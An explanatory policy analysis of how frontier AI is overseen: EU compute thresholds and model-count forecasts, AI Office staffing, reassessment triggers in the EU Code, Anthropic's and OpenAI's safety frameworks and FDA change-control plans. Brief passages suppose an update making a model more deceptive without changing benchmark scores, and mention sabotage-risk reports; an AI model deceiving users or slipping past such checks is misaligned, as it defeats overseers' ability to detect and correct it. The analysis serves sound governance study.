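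The cost test would have become less useful as computing got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10²⁶ operations already cost less than $100 million in 2024, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. A revenue test has a different weakness because it measures a company's sales rather than what its model can do. A start-up with billions from investors but no customers could train a model as capable as any other and still avoid the further duties.

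New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both state laws could still face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

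### How many models will cross

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year because developers keep using more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. They assumed that the total computing power available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with the forecast given three times the weight. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of the total to training released models, and for the following two years they assigned 30%. The rest went to running models and doing research.

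Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, the split had followed a steady pattern. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of all training compute. They assumed this pattern would continue, drew models at random from each size band until they had used up that band's share of the compute, and counted how many models crossed each threshold. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median, with the range that contained 90% of results in brackets.

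| End of year | Total over 10²⁵ | Total over 10²⁶ | New that year, within ten times of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column counts the new models each year that would exceed a threshold tied to the largest model trained so far. The other two columns are running totals, so the fairest comparison is with their yearly increases. The median total over 10²⁵ rises by 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, while about 15 new models exceed the moving threshold every year.

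Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. They had also used data from those years to build the model, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They warn that their database leaves out less prominent models, which would make the forecast too low. The forecast could also be too high, because some of the models they count will never be for sale in Europe and companies may hold back models that the rules would cover.

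Counts since then roughly agree with the forecast. In a list that runs to mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ and another 22 that it could not rule out, compared with a forecast of 45 by the end of that year. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. xAI's later Grok 4 brings the known total to three, the bottom of the forecast range for 2025.

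Outsiders may be losing track of how much compute the largest training runs use. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known run. Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest run had grown at that rate from Grok 3 in February 2025, it would have passed 2 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026. Either Grok 3 was ahead of the trend, growth has slowed, or developers no longer publish enough for anyone to tell. The Commission is legally required to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, which would give a better count than outside estimates.

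Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24, and more than 200 by 2030. It counts each large training run once, however many versions a company builds on it, so regulators would have many more cases if they examined each version separately.

### The people who have to examine them

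Independent experts drafted the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs said they had assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover many models besides the most advanced ones. They also asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office, and 200 people in total to implement the Act.

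The safety unit has fewer than half that many, with 36 people in late July 2026, according to Stan. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the European Parliament earlier in the year that the unit had more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office. More staff are coming, but reports differ on when. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an expansion by 38 people as already under way. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts about 40 new posts, probably the same ones, in 2027, split between the safety unit and a compliance unit, which together have 71 people.

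More money alone may not fix the AI Office's slow hiring. The chairs blamed the Commission's recruitment procedures as well as its pay, and pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which sought out experts itself and hired them quickly. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the British institute also began with more than twice the AI Office's budget, and at least two AI Office staff left for the institute in 2025.

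Suppose the safety unit has 40 people in 2027 and 40 new models exceed the fixed threshold that year, as in Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The unit would have one person-year per new model, and that time would also have to cover older models and serious incidents. Hiring 60 more specialists would raise this to two and a half person-years per new model. Keeping 40 people and using the moving threshold, which only 16 new models would exceed, would have the same effect, but nobody would examine the other 24.

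The number of companies is less alarming. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, within the chairs' range of 5 to 15, and some of those developers may not sell their models in Europe. Under the Act, developers do the assessments and the AI Office checks them. Much of what it checks, such as a company's procedures for managing risk, will be common to several models. The office can probably get to know a dozen companies well, even if it can't test every model they release.

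### Harmless models caught, capable models missed

Compute thresholds include some models they shouldn't and miss others. The lower European threshold, 10²³ operations, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list several kinds of model it could wrongly include. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would exceed the threshold even if it could only transcribe speech. The Commission therefore treats the threshold as a guide and excludes models with such narrow abilities.

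The 10²⁵ threshold produces false alarms mainly because it is out of date. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which was as advanced as any model when it came out in 2023. The largest known training run since then has used more than twenty times as many. A new model trained with as many operations as GPT-4 would still legally count as one of the most advanced, unless its developer persuaded the Commission otherwise.

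Models that a threshold misses are harder to find, because nobody has to report them. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably fall below 10²⁵. Small models can gain much of their ability through distillation, in which a developer trains them on the output of a larger model. Under the AI Act's recital, the developer must count the computation used to produce that output, but this is usually far less than the computation used to train the larger model.

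Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. Epoch's list of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations includes o1 but nothing from DeepSeek. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, matching a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take only 5 × 10²⁴ in 2027. A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that have fallen behind while missing models that are still competitive but were trained with less compute.

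Training compute also leaves out how a model is used after release. A reasoning model often gives better answers when it uses more computation on each question, and a company can run hundreds of copies together as agents. A developer could multiply the computation behind every answer by a hundred without changing the model's training compute.

The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts. This could catch a model like R1, but only if somebody notices it and has time to make the case. The same few people therefore still have to consider the models that the threshold misses one by one.

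### Staying just below a line

A developer can avoid these duties by training a slightly smaller model. But Heim and Koessler think compute is fairly hard to game this way, because with the same methods, a model trained with less compute is less capable. By contrast, a company that wanted a low score on a particular test could often get one without making its product much worse.

The further a planned training run is above a threshold, the more compute a developer must give up to get below it. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could get below the EU's threshold by cutting a tenth of it. If the industry's compute grows fivefold a year, that cut equals three to four weeks of growth, a small sacrifice to avoid years of paperwork. A company planning a run the size of Grok 4's would have to cut 98%, or nearly two and a half years of growth, to get below the EU's threshold, and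 80%, or one year, to get below the American one. The temptation is therefore strongest for companies well behind the leaders, whose models are less likely to be the most dangerous.

Outsiders would struggle to catch anyone doing this. When Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it can't distinguish a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ from one of 1.1 × 10²⁵. If regulators counted only the main training run, as Heim and Koessler recommend, a developer could also stop that run just below the threshold and do the rest of the training afterwards. The EU's broader count is harder to measure but closes this loophole.

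### Starting scrutiny without settling it

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by arguing that compute should decide which models get a closer look, and almost nothing else. Cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and investigate the risks, and the results should determine what safeguards the model needs. Regulators could require some precautions from the start, such as strong security against theft, as long as developers may drop any that prove unnecessary. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a thorough risk assessment only after finding that the concentration of a pollutant exceeds a set level.

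When crossing a threshold triggers only a closer look, false alarms do much less harm, because the developer of a harmless model faces some tests and paperwork instead of permanent restrictions. But a dangerous model below the threshold still never gets that closer look. That is a reason to set the threshold low, but a low threshold catches more models, and the AI Office already has too few people to examine them.

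The chairs of the Code's safety chapter suggested raising the threshold, among other remedies. If it were set at a tenth of the largest known training run, it would now be 5 × 10²⁵. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, 19 would fall below it, including GPT-4. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because another company has trained a bigger one. Kumar and Manning accept that a moving threshold makes sense only to the extent that a model's risk depends on how it compares with the leading models. A moving threshold could also leave developers unsure whether their next model will be covered, though regulators could reduce the uncertainty by fixing it for three months at a time.

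The chairs also suggested considering thresholds based on what models can do. Capability tests track risk more closely than compute does. In October 2025, the Commission's research arm published studies on using safety tests and the number of people a model reaches as criteria, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But tests are expensive and go out of date, and nobody can run them before a model is trained. Heim and Koessler would use them as a second stage, for models that exceed a compute threshold.

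The chairs also wanted developers to have a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. The Act already lets a developer argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the developer. If it refuses, they apply from the day the model crossed the compute threshold, so a developer can't safely ignore them while it waits. This is a sensible way to exempt harmless models that exceed a crude threshold, but each request gives the AI Office another case to judge.

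The Commission could instead keep the threshold where it is and state publicly which models it will examine first. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI similarly urges regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. Publishing an order of priority requires no change in the law and no new measure of risk, but a developer that knows it is far down the list has less reason to do its own assessment properly.

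## Triggers for assessing a model again after it changes

A compute threshold determines whether a developer has to assess a model, and the answer rarely changes after that. But the model keeps changing, even though European rules still treat it as the same model. A full assessment after every update would take too long, but without any reassessment everyone would be relying on an outdated description of the system. Developers and regulators therefore need triggers that show which updates require a new full assessment and which need only a light check.

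### Light checks and full assessments in the EU Code

One of the most detailed public sets of triggers is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code run light checks throughout a model's life, which can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards of scientific rigour. Each company chooses the "trigger points" for these checks and has to justify them in a written safety framework. The Code suggests basing them on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation the model uses to answer, or its "affordances", meaning what its surroundings let it do, such as use a particular tool. A developer might run a light check every month, after each doubling of training compute and whenever it gives the model a new tool.

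A full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the serious risks the model could pose, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. The testing must be far more thorough than in a light check. Testers get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and they must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities. Independent outside evaluators normally run tests as well. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks, so the testing alone takes about a month, whereas an automated light check might take an afternoon.

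If a light check or monitoring gives a worrying result, or if a serious incident occurs, the developer has to examine the model more broadly or more deeply, up to a full assessment. It can reuse any part of the previous assessment that still holds. For instance, an update that only adds a tool needn't lead to a new review of the training data.

The Code is weak here because it lets developers choose their own trigger points and light tests, and sets no minimum for either. A company could satisfy the wording with infrequent checks that almost never find anything. The Commission's AI Office can challenge the company's justification but has few staff to read it.

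### Changes that require a full assessment

Before a model goes on sale, its developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the Code requires the developer to update this report and carry out a new full assessment once the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation.

The Code gives several examples of such grounds. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances may change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. Other grounds can require a developer to reassess a model that it hasn't changed. Customers may start using the model in very different ways or building it into different products. There may be a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another developer's similar model. A better testing method may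 suggest that the earlier results were wrong.

Developers also set their own triggers. Each Model Report has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold, and the developer has to update the report if one occurs. Suppose a company argues that its model can't carry out a cyberattack because it can't run programs. The report should then list access to a programming tool as a condition that would invalidate the argument. If a product team later proposes such a tool, the company won't need to debate whether the change is material, because the report already lists it.

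When a developer deliberately changes a model, it has to finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. When something else triggers the assessment, such as an incident, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime. If the developer concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable, it has to add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

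Companies have more flexibility in reporting than in the assessment itself. A company normally sends the AI Office an updated report within five working days of approving it. The company can take up to 15 working days longer if it sends an interim report explaining why it went ahead and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

In the programming tool example, the product team would have to wait about a month. That gives the company a strong reason to decide that a change isn't material, and the company is the first to make that judgement. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "material". Measure 7.6 is a standard, in the sense discussed earlier, so it can cover kinds of change that nobody foresaw, but the people who apply it have an interest in the outcome.

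### The six-month update and its exceptions

The Code also requires reassessment on a schedule, which catches changes that nobody noticed or thought important. Developers must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each model that is among the most capable they have on the market, and the update must again be based on a full assessment.

The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk identified. The first exception doesn't include the word "materially", so on a literal reading even a small change rules it out. A series of updates that each seemed immaterial would therefore still lead to a full assessment within six months.

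The timer matters less for a company that releases a better model every few weeks. Each new model needs its own full assessment before release, but its release can also mean that older ones are no longer among the most capable models, and the timer stops applying to those. An older model then gets a new full assessment only if somebody decides that one of the other grounds applies, even though many customers may still be using it and its developer may still be changing it.

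### Models that need less outside scrutiny

Developers often release a smaller or slightly altered version of a model that they have already assessed. Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the work for these versions if they compare well with a "safe reference model". To serve as a reference for a particular risk, a model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. A model that was already on the market when the Commission published the chapter also meets this condition.
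- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exemption for older models is limited. A new version qualifies only if it is about as capable as its reference model or less capable, and leading models are now much more capable than those on sale when the chapter came out.

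A version counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it passes three tests against the reference:

- The developer can foresee no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The version scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
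- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there is no other reason to expect one.

Where the developer is unsure about the scores or the reference model, it has to leave a wide enough safety margin.

If a version passes, its developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If it passes for every risk, the six-month timer doesn't apply. The developer still has to do its own assessment before release and another after a material change, so most of the waived duties involve outside scrutiny. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do everything it skipped.

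These tests are better at detecting increases in ability than changes in behaviour. An update could make a model more likely to deceive its users without changing any of its benchmark scores. The developer would then have to rely on the third test, which covers only known differences, and a developer that hasn't tested for deception may not know about the change.

### How twelve small losses add up

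Every trigger that depends on change needs a baseline, an earlier version to compare the current one against. The choice of baseline can matter more than how much change the developer tolerates.

Suppose a model refuses 95 out of 100 dangerous requests on a safety test, and its developer orders a full assessment whenever the score falls by more than two points. Over the next year, the developer releases an update every month, and each one lowers the score by one point. The table shows what the developer sees with each baseline, assuming the current score is accepted after every full assessment.

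| Update | Score | Loss since previous version | Loss since last full assessment | Full assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 93 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 92 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 91 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 6 | 89 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 9 | 86 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 12 | 83 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

If the developer compares each update only with the previous version, it sees twelve separate drops of one percentage point and never orders a full assessment. By the end of the year, the model goes along with 17% of dangerous requests instead of 5%. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version would trigger an assessment at the third update, when the rate is still 8%.

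Small losses are also hard to measure. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move the score by a point between runs. A reviewer who looks only at the latest update may not be able to detect a loss, but a fall of several points since the last full assessment is much easier to see.

The better baseline still doesn't stop the decline. In the table, the assessors accept a score of 92 at the third update, and that version becomes the new baseline. They do the same three more times, so the developer pays for four full assessments and ends the year with the same score of 83. A fixed minimum prevents this. If the developer refuses to release anything that scores below 90, the sixth update can't go out, whatever the assessors accepted earlier. But a minimum gives no warning during the first five updates, so it makes sense to use it with the baseline comparison.

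Four assessments of 20 working days each would take 80 days, or about a third of a team's working year. If updates came weekly, an assessment would be due every three weeks, but each would take four weeks. The developer would then have to hold updates back, combine several into one release or accept a larger loss. With monthly updates, a six-month timer would require only two assessments a year, but the first would come after the sixth update instead of the third.

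The EU Code requires the cumulative comparison. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must check whether something has undermined the explanation in its current Model Report, which describes the model as it was at the last full assessment. Comparing the twelfth update only with the eleventh would therefore be wrong. However, the Code has no equivalent of the two-point limit, so two developers could reasonably disagree about whether the loss became material at the third update or the eighth.

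Appendix 2 is less clear about which models can serve as the baseline. A reference model must have completed a full assessment, but a model that used the exemptions may have skipped the outside testing. If such a model could serve as the reference for the next one, a developer could build a chain of models without outside testing, each slightly more capable than the last, because the Code allows minor increases. The AI Office could prevent this by accepting as references only models that completed every part of the assessment. The wording seems to support that reading, since the Code elsewhere treats the skipped tests as part of a full assessment.

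### Anthropic's early intervals

Anthropic has changed both its testing intervals and its baseline several times since 2023. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The company committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even during training. Effective compute measures a model's improvement by how much extra training compute would have produced it with unchanged training methods. Anthropic also committed to testing its models every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

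The fourfold interval came with a safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to design warning tests that a model would fail at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units and fail the warning test at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would face its next test at 396. It would fail, and Anthropic could pause training well before 600. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set out a similar approach, with tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

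In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline, according to its public log of the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). It attributed the delay to improving how well the tests drew out what the models could do. Some of the tests still left out basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that its methods couldn't confidently predict the size of such a buffer. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

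Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six. Its main argument, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, was that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse the rushed tests are. Suppose a dangerous change can happen at any time, and each round of testing has the same independent chance of finding it. With thorough tests every six months that catch 90% of such changes, a change goes unnoticed for about 3.7 months on average. With rushed tests every three months that catch 50%, it goes unnoticed for 4.5 months, so the slower schedule is better. If the rushed tests catch 70%, the average is 2.8 months and the faster schedule is better. The two schedules are equal when the rushed tests catch about 58%. In practice, a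 rushed test may miss the same problem for the same reason every time, which strengthens Anthropic's case.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, used a light check to decide whether a model needed a full assessment. A model needed one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had been fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests of risky subjects, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic measured the improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect directly. The official responsible for the policy could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

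This comparison was cumulative. If three successive updates each multiplied effective compute by 1.6, the third would have triggered a full assessment, because the total increase would have been about 4.1 times, above the fourfold threshold. But the policy no longer included the sixfold buffer that had helped to justify testing at fourfold intervals. Anthropic relied instead on a broader argument that each model was far enough from the danger level, supported by informal forecasts of how much the model might improve before the next round of testing.

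### Risk Reports that do not follow releases

In February 2026, Anthropic briefly used a fixed baseline, Claude Opus 4.5. It had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, because it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, and the assessments this required were more subjective than it liked. It published a report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February. With a fixed baseline, small improvements add up and can trigger a report even if no single one would. But once all of a company's new models exceed the baseline, every release triggers a report, and the trigger no longer helps anyone decide which releases to examine.

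Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect two weeks later and dropped both the fourfold trigger and the six-month limit on accumulated fine-tuning. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and internal ones that could pose significant additional risks. The report gives an overall judgement of the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition.

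Unlike system cards, in which Anthropic describes a new model's tests and behaviour, Risk Reports don't accompany individual releases. Version 3.0 linked the two with a rule for releases between reports. If Anthropic released a model significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model affected the report's analysis. For an internal model that posed significant additional risks, it had to do the same within 30 days.

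Anthropic revised this rule in version 3.3, in May 2026. The changelog for the current version, 3.4, from July, lists no further revision, so the current wording probably dates from May. Anthropic now has to publish an off-cycle analysis only if a new public model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. That analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document.

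The revision changed which earlier model a new one is compared with. Suppose a January Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases B, C and D at monthly intervals, each slightly more capable than the last and each with a system card that discusses the relevant risks. Version 3.0 would have required Anthropic to compare D with A, and the combined change might have been significant. The current rule allows it to compare D with C, a smaller change that might not be significant. In the example of the twelve updates, this kind of comparison never triggers a new assessment. The purpose of the revision was presumably to avoid publishing the same analysis twice, and readers do get a system card for each model. But short discussions, each about the latest change, can miss what a full report would find.

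The next Risk Report limits how long this can go on. But since July, a report has only had to cover the models available on a cutoff date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after the cutoff can be left out of that report, and the next one comes six months later, so the model may be on sale for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it.

Anthropic allows the 30 days because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months, which is difficult if staff have to add last-minute changes. It made much the same argument in 2024. Its reasons for rewriting the policy in February were broader. It argued that the overall danger depends on every leading developer, so a company that stopped to add safeguards while others went ahead could leave the world less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams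 and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports a further reason. Under the old policy, reaching a capability threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. The same problem can affect any trigger if the people who decide whether it has been met also face the consequences.

Williams and Freund object mainly to how much the new system relies on Anthropic's own judgement. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Under version 3.0, it had to commission an outside review only if a report covered extremely capable models and also left out important information. Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are too high, because it no longer implies that it will pause if it can't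 keep risks acceptable. Anthropic could now reassess a model and find an unacceptable risk without being committed to stop.

Their view became more favourable as they studied the policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company wouldn't honour. They also welcome the coverage of internal models. Since their analysis, Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report. This partly answers their objection. But Anthropic still decides for itself whether a new model is "significantly more capable", and it no longer has a fourfold figure that outsiders could use to check the decision.

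### Fixed capability levels at OpenAI

OpenAI relies more on fixed levels of capability. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks areas where models could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. The framework has two levels, High and Critical, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

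AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI combines automated tests, called "Scalable Evaluations", with less frequent and more rigorous "Deep Dives". The EU Code similarly separates light checks from full assessments. According to AiNews, OpenAI has expanded the automated tests because it updates models more often, and increasingly without a major new training run. OpenAI also treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a way to get more out of the same model. The company can reopen an assessment when new data appears, according to The Decoder.

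Before OpenAI releases a model, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to publishing its main safety findings with each frontier model, whereas Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule.

A fixed level is a good defence against gradual gains in capability. If twelve updates each bring a model slightly closer to the High level, the one that reaches it will trigger the safeguards, however small that update was. This works only if OpenAI tests every update well enough to notice when a model reaches the level. OpenAI also publishes comparisons between each new model and the previous one. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison, because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.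 This is a sensible way to show customers what is new, but a reader would have to go through several system cards to see a slow trend.

Models can also approach higher capability levels quickly. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that by 18 August, less than six months later, it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level. A company that assessed its models in March and reassessed them only every six months could have missed the change until September.

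### Which version each framework uses for comparison

| Framework | What starts a new assessment or analysis | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | A material change, an incident or another listed ground; six months for the most capable models | The current Model Report |
| EU Code, Appendix 2 | A claim that a version is similarly safe or safer | A safe reference model |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | The last fully assessed model |
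| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Models in the latest Risk Report |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | All models with a public risk analysis, including in system cards |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Automated tests, with less frequent deep studies | Fixed High and Critical levels |

The twelve updates in the example made a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests without making it more capable. This kind of drift is harder to catch under some of the frameworks. The EU Code lists changes in a model's tendencies as a ground for reassessment, so the developer should reassess the model once the total drop in refusals becomes material. If the model is among the developer's most capable, the six-month timer provides another chance to catch the drop. Anthropic's off-cycle rule for public models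 applies only to gains in capability, so the drop might not be assessed until the next Risk Report. At OpenAI, refusing fewer requests does not bring a model closer to the High level, so the company would have to notice the problem when it reviewed the model's safeguards.

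## Approving a plan or a process instead of each update

A developer that has to stop for a month of testing after every material change will make fewer changes or classify fewer of them as material. Regulators of medical devices and cars had this problem before AI companies did, and they dealt with it by doing much of the review beforehand. They examine either a list of planned changes or the developer's process for making changes. The developer can then release updates within the agreed limits without seeking approval again.

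Such a plan is a rule in Kaplow's sense, though it covers only one product, so it takes extra work at the start. Suppose a regulator would spend 100 hours reviewing each update and 250 hours reviewing a plan. The plan would save time from the third update onwards, so it suits a developer that retrains its software every few months much better than one that retrains every few years.

### The three parts of an FDA plan

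In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting makers of AI devices describe such changes in advance, and Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each.

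The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends that a plan have three parts, which FDA had explained at length in the December 2024 edition.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and how well the device should perform afterwards. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, "retrain on new scans from the same type of machine to reduce false alarms" could qualify if it came with figures, but "improve the model" would be too vague.

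The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker has to choose its acceptance criteria before it has any results, and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. FDA also asks for comparisons with both the original device and the latest modified version, which helps expose a series of small losses in performance.

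The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It also explains how the protocol's tests address those risks.

### Which changes qualify

A planned change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness and must keep the device within its intended use. FDA considers three types of change potentially suitable: retraining on the same kind of data to improve performance, adding new inputs or compatible equipment, and some changes in how doctors use the device, such as using it for a particular group within the patients it already covers. FDA may accept a change for one device and refuse it for another that carries more risk.

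In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a company sells software that helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. Its plan allows it to add phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The company tests two new phones, finds that the software works equally well on them, updates the instructions and releases the new version. It would need a new application to use heat-sensing cameras, which the plan doesn't include, or to sell a version directly to patients, who would face risks that the plan doesn't cover.

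Even an accidental improvement can fall outside a plan. The FDA gives the example of hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it as planned and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan includes no method for testing predictions.

### When an update fails or falls outside the plan

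If a new version misses the acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out that only an "unresolvable" failure prevents release. The maker can rerun the test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, which is sensible when, for example, a corrupted file spoiled the first test. But the maker diagnoses its own failure, and anyone who repeats a test often enough will eventually pass by luck.

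A version can also perform well and still break the plan. In another of FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The maker therefore needs to submit a new application, even though FDA had agreed to retraining for that group.

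A change outside the plan falls under FDA's ordinary rules, which require a new application for a significant change and only a record for a minor one. If the maker releases a significant change without that application, FDA can treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and seek a seizure or an injunction. Amending the plan generally requires FDA's approval too.

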